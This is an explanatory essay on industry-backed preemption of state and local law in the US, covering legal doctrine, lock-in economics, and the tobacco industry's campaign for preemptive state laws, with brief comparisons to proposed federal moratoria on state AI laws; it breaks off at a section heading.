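# Industry-backed preemption and the timing of regulation, from tobacco to AI

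## What preemption is and why its timing matters

In American law, preemption means that a higher level of government overrides a lower government's laws on a subject, or bars it from making any. A state legislature can preempt its cities, and Congress can preempt the states. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, lists drugs, medical devices, banking, air travel, securities, car safety and tobacco among the industries shaped by preemptive federal statutes.

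Industries often ask for preemption. From the 1980s, tobacco companies sought it in state after state to stop cities from restricting smoking, and since 2025 large technology companies and their allies in Congress have sought it against state AI laws. A preemptive law determines who may make a rule. While in force, it also affects when governments regulate, because the product can keep spreading while lower governments wait.

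### Cities, states and Congress

The United States has a federal government, fifty state governments, and local governments within each state, chiefly counties and cities. A city's position under its state is much weaker than a state's position under Congress.

The US Constitution does not mention cities, as Randolph notes in *Public Health Preemption Law*, a Georgetown University backgrounder. Their powers come from the state, and the state can take them back. The classic statement of this rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907). Pennsylvania had passed a law that let two neighbouring cities merge if a majority of their combined voters approved. Pittsburgh had about 322,000 people and Allegheny about 130,000. Most Allegheny voters opposed the merger, but Pittsburgh's voters outnumbered them. Allegheny residents argued that the merger would raise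 their taxes and so take their property without due process of law. The Court described cities as "convenient agencies" through which a state exercises its own powers, and held that the state may change or withdraw those powers, merge the city or abolish it, with or without the residents' consent.

Each state's constitution limits its legislature's power over local governments, and those limits differ by state. The U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal body, contrasted Dillon's Rule, which treats cities as "creatures of the state", with home rule, which gives them a sphere of their own. Home rule sometimes protects cities. Randolph reports that a California court relied on it to stop the legislature from interfering with local tax collection through a law against soda taxes. Usually, though, the legislature prevails. The American Public Health Association's policy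 statement *Impact of Preemptive Laws on Public Health* (2015) describes a case from Nashville, where the board of health required nutrition information on restaurant menus. The restaurant industry went to the Tennessee legislature, which took that power away from boards of health and then overrode the governor's veto.

States have more protection from preemption than cities do, because a state is not an agency of Congress in the way that a city is an agency of its state. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law defeats a state law that conflicts with it. But Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists (for business regulation, mainly the power over interstate commerce), and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people.

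### What each clause does to one ordinance

Suppose a city called Millbrook passes an ordinance that bans smoking inside restaurants and bars and also bans cigarette vending machines. A year later, the state legislature passes its own smoking act. Whether Millbrook's ordinance survives, in whole or in part, depends on how the legislature wrote the act.

The simplest case is express preemption, in which the act contains a sentence such as "no city may regulate smoking in restaurants or bars". That sentence invalidates Millbrook's smoking ban. Small differences in wording matter. Many federal statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court applied a clause of that kind in 2012, the Congressional Research Service explains, to strike down California slaughterhouse rules that went beyond federal law, even though slaughterhouses could have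 obeyed both. But the Court has read similar clauses in two other statutes to allow state requirements that match the federal ones.

Implied preemption does not require such a sentence. Even if the act does not mention cities, a Millbrook bar owner who is fined can argue in court that the legislature meant to displace the ordinance. Federal courts recognise two versions of this argument, and state courts ask broadly similar questions about cities. In field preemption, the higher government has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left no room for additions. For example, the state act might already cover seating, ventilation, signs and penalties in detail. In conflict preemption, the two laws clash. The act might require all large restaurants to offer a smoking section, so that their owners cannot obey both laws, or it might be meant to leave the choice to owners, a purpose Millbrook's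 ban would defeat.

Either way, a court has to work out what the legislature intended, which is slow and hard to predict. Worth County, Iowa, passed an ordinance on air and water pollution from large livestock operations in 2001. In 2004 the state's supreme court struck it down, finding that the legislature had meant statewide law to govern livestock. Federal courts sometimes begin with a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace state laws on health and safety. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it covers express preemption clauses.

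Legislatures can also adjust how much a preemptive law displaces, and for how long. The table shows the main devices, each applied to Millbrook.

| Device | What the state act provides | Effect on Millbrook's ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling preemption | Restaurants and bars must have a nonsmoking section, and no city may require more on smoking or cigarette sales | Both bans fall; owners owe only the nonsmoking section |
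| Floor preemption | The same nonsmoking section, as a minimum | Both bans stand; a city rule weaker than the state's would fall |
| Vacuum preemption | No city may regulate smoking or cigarette sales, and the state sets no rule | Both bans fall and nothing replaces them |
| Savings clause | A ceiling, but cities keep their power over vending machines | The smoking ban falls; the vending machine ban survives |
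| Grandfathering | A ceiling, but ordinances already in force may stay | Both bans stand; the next town cannot copy them |
| Sunset | A ceiling that expires after five years unless the legislature renews it | Both bans fall, and Millbrook regains its power in year six |
| Moratorium | No city may enforce smoking or cigarette rules for five years; the state need set no rule | Both bans lie idle for five years |

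The first three devices follow a scheme from the training slides of ChangeLab Solutions (2018), a public-health law organisation: maximum standards (ceilings), minimum standards (floors) and no standards (vacuums). A floor does little to help a firm that wants the same rule everywhere, because Millbrook can keep its ban while the next town has a looser rule. Firms that ask for uniformity are therefore asking for a ceiling, and most of the dispute over preemption is about ceilings and vacuums.

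A savings clause may not protect state lawsuits from preemption. The federal car-safety statute has one, under which complying with federal standards does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. In a 2000 case against Honda, the Supreme Court held, partly because of that clause, that the statute did not expressly preempt such a suit, but that federal law still preempted it by implication.

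If a preemption law grandfathers existing rules, the cut-off date largely determines which ones survive. When Congress overrode state rules on vehicle emissions in 1967, it made an exception only for California, which had regulated early. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), describes the result as two standards, California's and everyone else's, which the industry found tolerable. Grandfathering may also prevent a rule from being updated. If the act protects Millbrook's ordinance only as it stood on the cut-off date, the city cannot later extend it to e-cigarettes. Grandfathering can also shield existing products and businesses from new rules, as when a city exempts bars that already have smoking rooms.

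A moratorium and a sunset both end on a set date. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposes blocking state AI laws, ordinary preemption replaces state laws with a federal one, while a moratorium temporarily pauses state authority and requires no federal standard. Congress imposed a moratorium on certain internet taxes in 1998, initially for three years. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* treats three years as a plausible learning period, but not the ten years that the House proposed for AI in 2025. A single clause can be both a moratorium and a sunset. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), for example, a 2026 House AI bill would preempt state rules on model development for three years and leave generally applicable state laws alone.

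### The limit in *Murphy v. NCAA*

Congress cannot simply order a state not to pass a law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), or *Murphy v. NCAA*. A 1992 federal statute barred most states from authorising sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal offence. In 2014 New Jersey repealed its own ban for most casinos and racetracks. The NCAA, which runs college sports, and other leagues sued and won in the lower courts.

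The Supreme Court reversed. It relied on two of its decisions from the 1990s, which held that Congress may not order a state to regulate radioactive waste or order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. The leagues replied that those laws required states to act, whereas the betting statute only prohibited certain actions. The Court called this distinction "empty" because both kinds of law give orders to a legislature, and the Constitution gives Congress power over individuals, not over states.

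To preempt state law, a federal provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must be best read as regulating private actors. A provision worded as a command to states can still meet the second requirement. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws relating to airline "rates, routes, or services", but the Court treated it as valid because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set fares and routes free of state control. The betting provision, by contrast, gave private parties no right and placed no duty on them. Congress could have banned sports betting outright, and a state's permission would then have been no defence. Seven justices joined the central holding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018).

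The Court reasoned partly that voters know whom to credit or blame when Congress regulates, but not when a state acts, or refrains from acting, on federal orders. This reasoning bears directly on preemption as a political tactic. The ruling still let Congress use cooperative federalism, in which states may run a federal programme under federal standards or leave the federal government to run it.

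Whether *Murphy* rules out a moratorium with no federal rule behind it remains in dispute. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the case to mean that Congress must create some federal scheme that governs private conduct. Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, argues that it need not. On this view, a moratorium gives people a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state laws passed after a certain date, and a right needs no regulatory apparatus; the First Amendment has none. A hard case for this view is a law that California passes before the moratorium and Montana copies afterwards. Only Californians must obey it, so it is hard to name any conduct that Congress has protected. Riggs answers that the airline statute also applies to categories of law and does not protect particular conduct. The airline case seems to help Riggs, since Congress was removing federal controls and wanted to keep states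 from restoring them. But some federal constraints on airlines remained, and the Court mentioned them. Riggs defends only the legality of broad preemption without a federal standard, and thinks it would be a bad idea.

Cities have no such protection. Under *Hunter*, the federal Constitution allows a state legislature to forbid Millbrook to pass a smoking law, even if the state enacts none of its own. A state can therefore create a regulatory vacuum with much less legal risk than Congress can.

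### Uniform rules against local ones

The case for uniform rules is strongest when the regulated activity crosses state borders. Congress created the federal aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that were flying under separate rules. Even APHA, which generally opposes preemption, accepts the federal ban on smoking aboard aircraft, because an airline could not comply with each state's law as the plane flew over it.

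For most products, manufacturers can comply with different state rules, but doing so is expensive. According to economic theory, as Fu and Phillips-Robins summarise it, each subject should be regulated by the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own decisions. A state that makes a national manufacturer redesign a product does not meet the second condition, because buyers in other states pay part of the cost. National rules also suit industries with large economies of scale, where one design serves the whole country, and technical fields where recruiting fifty separate staffs of experts would be wasteful or impossible. Few states could match the scientific staff of the Food and Drug Administration.

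Local rules do better where conditions vary, where officials know the local trade, and where nobody yet knows what works. According to APHA, local smoking restrictions became the model for state laws, and local menu-labelling rules led to state laws and then to a federal law in 2010. This spread of a law from one jurisdiction to others is called policy diffusion, and a ceiling imposed early stops it before it starts. Local laws are also easier to pass and strengthen, so cities can act sooner. The legal scholar Roderick Hills, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, argues that state regulation makes Congress a more honest and accountable regulator.

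Industry usually calls differing state and local laws a "patchwork", and the complaint can be fair. APHA concedes this but replies that firms have no constitutional right to escape rules that communities think important. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from past technologies that differing state laws do not usually justify preemption by themselves; the market must also be truly national, with gains from scale that outweigh the value of local choice. A single national rule can also be burdensome. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complain that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. Hung (2026), writing on a proposed federal bar to state AI laws, doubts that uniformity is inherently stabilising and favours cooperative federalism with room for local experiment.

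### What time adds to the question

These arguments mostly compare one set of rules with another and ignore how the product spreads in the meantime. Suppose twenty Millbrook bars have smoking lounges when a five-year moratorium begins, and ten more bars build one each year. The same ordinance that would have closed twenty lounges at the start would close seventy when the moratorium ends. Millbrook would have the same legal power as before, but using it would be much harder, because the owners would have loans to repay and staff who would come to the council meeting to object.

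A product is entrenched when so many users, firms, workers and budgets depend on it that restricting it has become costly and politically hard. The window for regulation is the period before that point when enough is known to write a useful rule and some government has the power to make it. A ban on lower-level rules takes that power away from some governments during the window. Little may be lost if the higher government makes a good rule in the meantime, but if it makes none, the window can close before any government acts.

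Delay can also have benefits. Millbrook's first ordinance might have been a bad one, and five years of evidence might produce a better one. But rules become harder to change as firms and officials build around them. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has the best chance of a workable national rule after state laws have begun to conflict and before they are deeply entrenched. Waiting too long can therefore undermine the case for uniformity too. Lawmakers have to weigh the savings from a single rule against the rules that never get made while they are still feasible. If a product gets harder to regulate each year, what does a ban on lower-level rules prevent, and when is the ban worth it?

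## How a product becomes hard to regulate

In 1900 American adults smoked an average of about 54 cigarettes a year, roughly one a week. The average peaked at 4,345 in 1963, about twelve a day for every adult, including non-smokers. *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (National Academies, 2007), the source of these figures, attributes the early growth partly to the Bonsack machine, which had mechanised cigarette making by the 1880s. Factories could then produce extra cigarettes at almost no extra cost, and prices fell by half.

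No national survey counted smokers in 1900. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42.4% in 1965 to a preliminary 9.1% in 2025, according to federal health interview survey figures in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). Total sales kept growing after 1965. Infoplease's *Cigarette Consumption, United States, 1900-2011* gives 2.5 billion cigarettes for 1900, 528.8 billion for 1965 and 631.5 billion for 1980. Consumption per adult fell by about a tenth between 1965 and 1980, but manufacturers sold about a fifth more cigarettes because the adult population grew.

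A product becomes hard to regulate when particular people would lose from a rule and can resist it, not simply when the product is widely used. With cigarettes, those people were smokers, firms that had invested in the trade, officials who relied on tobacco revenue, and businesses that sold cigarettes or served smokers. Over time, Congress also wrote laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

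### Smokers, suppliers and budgets

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) recounts what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found when it tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before they were 18, and more than half were regular smokers by that age. The FDA blamed tobacco for more than 400,000 deaths a year, but it rejected a ban because it concluded that one would likely be "dangerous". Smokers might suffer extreme withdrawal, the health system might not be able to treat them all, and a black market would probably sell cigarettes even more dangerous than the legal ones. So the FDA treated the number of dependent smokers as a reason not to ban cigarettes, even though it wanted to regulate them.

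In 1964, Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, had similarly warned Congress that putting smoking products under the food and drug law might outlaw cigarettes. He said Americans would not accept that after their experience with Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933.

Suppliers had invested money that they could not recover by stopping production. A cigarette factory had high fixed costs and very low costs per extra cigarette, so a rule that cut sales saved its owner little. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis make the general point that a firm will keep using inferior equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running something better.

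Growers had a different kind of stake. From the 1930s, federal law limited how much tobacco each farm could sell, and the right to sell a given amount, called a quota, became a valuable asset in itself. Congress ended the system in 2004 and paid quota owners and growers about $10 billion, which is a rough measure of what they had at stake.

Governments earned money from cigarettes too. In 1965 the federal tax of eight cents on a pack of twenty would have raised about $2.1 billion at that year's consumption, and most states had their own taxes. In 1998 the largest manufacturers settled lawsuits with 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, in amounts that rise and fall with cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal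 against a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and dozens of state attorneys general asked for a smaller bond.

Tax revenue does not always protect a product, because taxes also raise its price. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026) lists cigarette taxes among the causes of the long decline in smoking. A higher tax rate still raises more revenue as long as sales fall more slowly than the rate rises, so governments have reason to tax cigarettes heavily but keep them legal.

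Businesses that did not make cigarettes also had a stake in them. When the FDA proposed its rule in 1995, it received over 700,000 submissions, more than on any other subject in its history, and retailers and advertisers joined the manufacturers in suing to block the rule. Restaurants had a stake because some of their customers smoked. At the 1965 smoking rate of 42.4%, about 89% of tables of four adults would include at least one smoker if people sat down at random. At today's rate of 9.1%, about 32% would. Smokers probably sit together more than chance would suggest, so the real shares are lower, but a restaurant owner still had much more reason to fear a smoking ban in 1965 than today.

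### Increasing returns and lock-in

These interests generally grow as a product spreads, and early growth can feed on itself. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models people choosing between competing technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it, a property economists call increasing returns.

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, reproduces a simple version with two technologies, A and B. Half the population prefers A and the other half B. Before anyone has adopted either, a user who prefers B gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, and the reverse holds for a user who prefers A. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everyone. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the next user who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

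8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, which means *a* − *b* > 20.

People arrive in random order, so at first the lead drifts back and forth. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, every new arrival chooses it and the market is locked in. Even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict which technology will win, since that depends on who happened to arrive early. Economists call such an outcome path-dependent because it depends on the order of past choices as well as on present conditions.

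Lock-in can also favour the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, the first user gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but each ten adoptions add 1 to A's payoff and 3 to B's. Every user in turn chooses A, although B would be better than A once more than 30 people had adopted it. Timing matters to a regulator because the subsidy needed to change a user's choice grows as more people adopt A. A subsidy of slightly more than 6 would have persuaded the first user to choose B, but after 50 people have adopted A, the next user needs more than 11. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, compares this to an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. Small inducements to individual drivers would not change the side, so a government would need some other method.

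Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, added the role of habit. The QWERTY keyboard took shape in the 1870s, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors sold other layouts, some of them more sensible in David's view. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. By the 1890s manufacturers adapted to the typists, because changing a keyboard was cheaper than retraining a typist. David attributed the lock-in to parts that had to work together, costs that fell with scale, and investments, including training, that people could not easily reverse.

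Cigarettes fit this account only in part. They lack the compatibility problem that entrenched QWERTY, because a smoker does not need other people to smoke the same brand. But mass production did make them cheaper, and users were again the hardest part of the system to change, since a manufacturer could alter its blend more easily than a dependent smoker could quit.

Many of the famous lock-in stories are weaker than they first appeared. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in Dvorak's favour, but Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that August Dvorak himself supervised the Navy study. They also examined the common claim that VHS beat Sony's Betamax despite being the inferior format. Betamax had a two-year head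 start in the United States, but VHS outsold it within months because its larger cassettes recorded for longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices persist and that leaving an established path often costs something. They call this a market failure only if people knew enough to choose better and some feasible arrangement would have led them to the better choice. They think such cases are rare, because people can make money by correcting a bad outcome. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. Puffert answers that nobody foresees the payoffs of a new product well, so a market can lock in to one option before anyone knows which is better. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the typing schools, which are central to David's explanation.

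Whether the market picked the best product matters less for regulation, because even the best product available can be hard to restrict. The criticism does show that an early lead is poor evidence of entrenchment, since Betamax lost its lead so quickly. But it also assumes that people make informed choices, and most smokers started as minors. In politics and law, nobody can simply buy out a bad arrangement and profit from a better one, and Liebowitz and Margolis themselves write that they are "less sanguine" about avoiding path dependence "where law evolves from law".

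### How cigarettes became part of the law

Federal tobacco law developed in this way, with each decision building on earlier ones. The table lists some of the main decisions, as the Supreme Court recounts them, with Infoplease's consumption figure for the nearest available year.

| Year | Decision | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | The FDA's predecessor disclaims authority over tobacco unless sellers make medical claims | 285 (1915) |
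| 1929 | Congress rejects a bill to extend the food and drug law to tobacco | 1,485 (1930) |
| 1938 | Congress passes a new food and drug law, with no sign that it considered tobacco | 1,976 (1940) |
| 1965 | Congress requires a health warning on packs and forbids any other | 4,259 (1965) |
| 1976 | Congress removes tobacco from the reach of the consumer product safety agency | 4,123 (1975) |
| 1996 | The FDA claims authority over cigarettes | 2,515 (1995) |

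The early decisions attracted little attention, and officials had little evidence of harm. Lung cancer was still rare in the first decades of the twentieth century, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999). In 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public-health officer, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. By then the average adult was smoking about fifteen times as much as in 1915.

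A week after that report, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, proposed to require health warnings on cigarettes. Its final rule would have made every pack and advertisement state that smoking may cause death from cancer. Congress asked for a delay and then passed its own law in 1965. The law required a milder warning, on packs only: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It expressly preempted any other health warning on packs and declared a policy of protecting commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing the public.

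The ban on other warnings was due to expire on 1 July 1969. As that date approached, two agencies proposed stricter rules on cigarette advertising. Congress then banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television and strengthened the warning. But it also extended the ban on other package warnings indefinitely and barred the Federal Trade Commission from acting on its proposal until July 1971. A few years later, the American Public Health Association asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate high-tar cigarettes. A court ruled that the commission had the power to do so, but Congress removed that power before the commission could use it.

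In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority to regulate cigarettes, after disclaiming it for decades. It argued that nicotine is a drug and that cigarettes are devices for delivering it. To keep cigarettes from minors, its rules banned sales to anyone under 18, confined vending machines to adult-only places, and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text. In 2000 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress had not given the agency this authority.

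The food and drug law allows a medical device to be sold only with reasonable assurance that it is safe for its intended use, and the FDA had documented at length that cigarettes are not. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the agency would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all on the premise that cigarettes would stay on sale, and a farm statute still in force described tobacco marketing as "one of the greatest basic industries of the United States". Because a ban would contradict Congress, the majority concluded that cigarettes "simply do not fit" within the food and drug law.

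The FDA had tried to avoid this result by arguing that judging safety should include weighing the effects of taking a product off the market, and that on this measure, leaving cigarettes on sale was safer than banning them. The Court answered that safety depends on whether a product's benefits to its user outweigh its risks, and that the FDA's argument treated continued smoking as a benefit to health.

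The majority also did not believe that Congress would give an agency power over an industry that made up so large a part of the economy unless it said so plainly.

Justice Breyer dissented, joined by three colleagues, according to Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. The majority opinion describes several of the dissent's objections, including that it is "perverse" to read a safety law as forcing the agency to ban dangerous products outright, and that Congress's later tobacco laws could just as well mean something else. The first objection is serious, because on the majority's reading the FDA could regulate a risky product that had some safe use but could do nothing about a deadlier product that Congress wanted to keep on sale. The majority could reply that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected bills to give the FDA this power,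 and that elected legislators are entitled to make such choices. Still, when Congress wrote the 1965 law, it named the protection of commerce as a reason for restraint. The industry's economic weight had helped shape a law that then kept the FDA from regulating tobacco.

### What Congress allowed in 2009

Nine years later, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The law's findings, in the U.S. Congress' *111th Congress Public Law 31*, describe tobacco products as "inherently dangerous" and their use by children as "a pediatric disease". But the Act forbids the agency to ban all cigarettes or to require that their nicotine yield fall to zero, and it similarly protects smokeless tobacco, cigars, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco. The stated reason, in the statutory text on CustomsMobile, is "the importance of a decision" of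 this kind.

Within that limit, the FDA can restrict sales and advertising, and it can set product standards that are "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 111-58, Part 1* describes this test, which is close to the comparison of overall health effects that the Court had refused to let the agency make in 2000. In January 2025 the agency used its power to set standards to propose a limit on nicotine in cigarettes, in the Federal Register's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025).

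The Act also exempted existing products from the review that new products face. Under the tobacco provisions of the U.S. Code (2011), a product can stay on the American market without this review if it was sold there on 15 February 2007, the day sponsors introduced an earlier version of the bill. The maker of a later product generally has to show that selling it is appropriate for the protection of public health, or that it is substantially equivalent to an eligible older product. The rule therefore placed the burden of proof on makers of new products, including nearly all e-cigarettes, and exempted the cigarettes that had caused the harm. Similarly, the Act banned fruit, sweet and clove flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which had far more smokers.

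Grandfathering had a practical justification, because taking every product off the market until the agency finished its reviews would have been much like the ban it had already called dangerous. But grandfathering also made the most harmful product the standard against which the agency judged some new ones.

### Signs of entrenchment

Entrenchment slows regulation but does not make it impossible. The share of adults who smoke has fallen by more than three-quarters since 1965. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution attributes the decline to taxes, price rises, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes. Legislatures and city councils were responsible for much of this, since the FDA had no authority over cigarettes until 2009. The decline took sixty years, and 47.7 million adults still used some tobacco product in 2024, according to Agaku (2026).

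Anyone who wants to know how entrenched another product is can look for similar signs.

| Channel | What to measure | The case of cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people use it, how often, and what happens to them without it | 42.4% of adults in 1965, with withdrawal for many who stop |
| Investment | Money that owners would lose if sales stopped | About $10 billion paid to quota owners and growers |
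| Public revenue | Government income that rises and falls with sales | About $2.1 billion in federal tax in 1965, and settlement payments after 1998 |
| Constituencies | Trades that would fight a rule although they do not make the product | Retailers and advertisers in the suit against the FDA |
| Law | Statutes that presuppose the product, keep agencies away from it or exempt it | Six federal laws from 1965 to 1992, and the 2007 cut-off date |

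The number of people who use a product can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to regulate without considering what they would do if they lost it. Liebowitz and Margolis mention that consumers moved from eight-track tapes to cassettes in the 1970s and from records to CDs in the 1980s. Many people owned the old formats, but they could give them up easily because a replacement did the same job.

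If lawmakers require much more of a new product than of an existing one with the same risks, the difference shows how much the existing product has gained from being established. In 2009, a company needed the FDA's permission to sell a new kind of cigarette but not an old one.

Repeated measurements are better than a single figure because they show whether a product is becoming harder to regulate. The simplest method is to estimate the cost of the same rule at two dates, as with Millbrook's smoking lounges before and after the moratorium.

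## The tobacco industry's preemption campaign in its own documents

American cities began to restrict smoking in the late 1970s, soon after Congress barred the consumer product safety agency from regulating cigarettes. *Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel et al., 1997), a survey of state laws and bills, reports that about 1,006 communities had passed a tobacco control ordinance by the end of 1995. The manufacturers responded by asking state legislatures to take away the power of cities and counties to pass such ordinances. In public they argued for uniform rules and for business owners' right to choose. Lawsuits later forced them to hand over internal files, in which executives discussed the campaign mostly in terms of sales.

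### How the files became public

The states' lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers forced the tobacco companies to give the other side their memos, budgets, draft speeches and lobbying plans. *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, by White, Bero and colleagues, describes how these documents became public. The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement required the companies to keep them on public websites, but only for ten years, so the University of California, San Francisco, copied them into a permanent archive, the Legacy Tobacco Documents Library. The files run to more than 32 million pages. Each page has a Bates number, a serial number that lawyers stamp on documents during litigation, so anyone can look up a quotation and read what surrounds it.

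White and colleagues studied how the industry reacted to ASSIST, a federal programme launched in 1991 that paid for anti-smoking coalitions in 17 states. Their first broad search returned over 21,000 documents, many only because they contained the verb "assist". They also had to account for staff typing "x" or "xx" before people's names to keep them confidential. They reviewed about 1,350 documents and analysed the 166 that dealt with plans to counter the programme.

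The industry's internal documents are strong evidence of what executives wanted, because the executives were writing for each other and not for voters. They are weaker evidence of what anyone then did. In 1995, for example, a public relations firm proposed a $40,000 campaign against ASSIST to the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, but White and colleagues could not establish whether anyone paid for it. The documents are weaker still as evidence of results, because an executive reporting to colleagues has reason to take credit for a law that might have passed anyway. White and colleagues did not try to show that the industry's efforts caused any outcome.

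The record also has gaps, some of them deliberate. In a 1993 email numbered 2073248267A, Josh Slavitt of Philip Morris asked a colleague to send material to a friendly author without any trace of the company and, if there was a cover note, to "shred it".

Most of the people who have published extracts from the documents oppose the industry. The National Cancer Institute, which ran ASSIST, published the study by White and colleagues. *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption*, a quote sheet from the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (ANR), mixes quotations from internal documents with remarks that lobbyists made to newspapers. SourceWatch, a wiki that reproduces many of the documents, funded its tobacco pages with money from an anti-smoking foundation. Readers can use the Bates numbers to catch misquotations, but not to tell how much attention executives gave to other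 subjects.

### From city councils to statehouses

Industry lobbyists spoke openly about their trouble with local governments. In 1986 Raymond Pritchard of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, told a trade journal that the companies had a reasonably good record against state smoking restrictions and a worse one against local measures, and warned that they could lose "in bits and pieces". Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute pointed out in 1990 that the country had 95,000 local governments, and a year later he told a newspaper, "We can't be everywhere at once." The 1,006 communities with ordinances in 1995 were only about 1% of local governments, so the companies were worried mainly about further ordinances. Victor Crawford, who had lobbied for the Institute and later turned against it, told a medical journal in 1995, "We could never win at the local level".

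Local smoking ordinances were hard for the industry to fight partly because each one had to be fought separately. Bob McAdam of the Tobacco Institute expected at least 90 battles over local ordinances in Minnesota in 1995 alone, and warned in memo TI13850203 that they would add significantly to costs. In 1994 the companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars trying to stop New York City from restricting smoking in restaurants, and they failed. The next year the Institute set aside $279,700, roughly what the companies had spent in New York City, for a plan to preempt local smoking rules across New York State.

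Small local groups also had more influence on a council than on a legislature, as Tina Walls of Philip Morris admitted. In a draft speech dated 8 July 1994, which begins at number 2041183751, she compared the industry's opponents to Pac-Man because they ate up one community at a time. Her solution was statewide preemption. ASSIST made preemption more urgent because it gave local groups staff and money. Susan Stuntz of the Tobacco Institute told its executive committee in 1992 that the programme would strike "in our most vulnerable areas", by which she meant localities and private workplaces.

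By then preemption was already the industry's policy. In a 1992 memo (no. 513331953), Kurt Malmgren wrote that industry leaders saw preemptive state laws as "the most effective means to counter local challenges". ANR lists Malmgren under R.J. Reynolds, but he may have worked for the Tobacco Institute. A Tufts University catalogue lists a memo about expanding the local programme from Malgrem, evidently the same man, to Samuel Chilcote, who ran the Institute. The number on the 1992 memo may mean only that R.J. Reynolds kept a copy, since White and colleagues cite an Institute plan with a number in the same range.

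Philip Morris's marketing plan for 1992 to 1996 (document 2046454338) listed "Pass state preemption" among its long-term goals. It also proposed a "Rollback Program" to reverse local limits on how shops displayed and sold cigarettes. A draft by Walls of Philip Morris set the aim as a law in all fifty states, and she was "dead serious" about it. In an October 1994 speech (document 2040236685), her colleague Ellen Merlo combined two policies as "Accommodation/Pre-emption", according to SourceWatch's *1994 Ellen Merlo speech*. Accommodation was the industry's word for separate smoking sections in place of bans.

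In a 1995 internal speech, *Worldwide Regulatory Affairs Issues Review, Prospects and Plans*, Steven Parrish of Philip Morris said that "we have successfully passed preemptive legislation in 17 states" and that the goal was all fifty. SourceWatch's *Preemptive legislation* reproduces the passage, though without a Bates number. The figure of 17 was probably accurate, since the company's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, had used it in a letter a few months earlier, and later counts by public health researchers are close to it. Parrish's claim of credit for the laws is harder to check.

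### Public reasons and private ones

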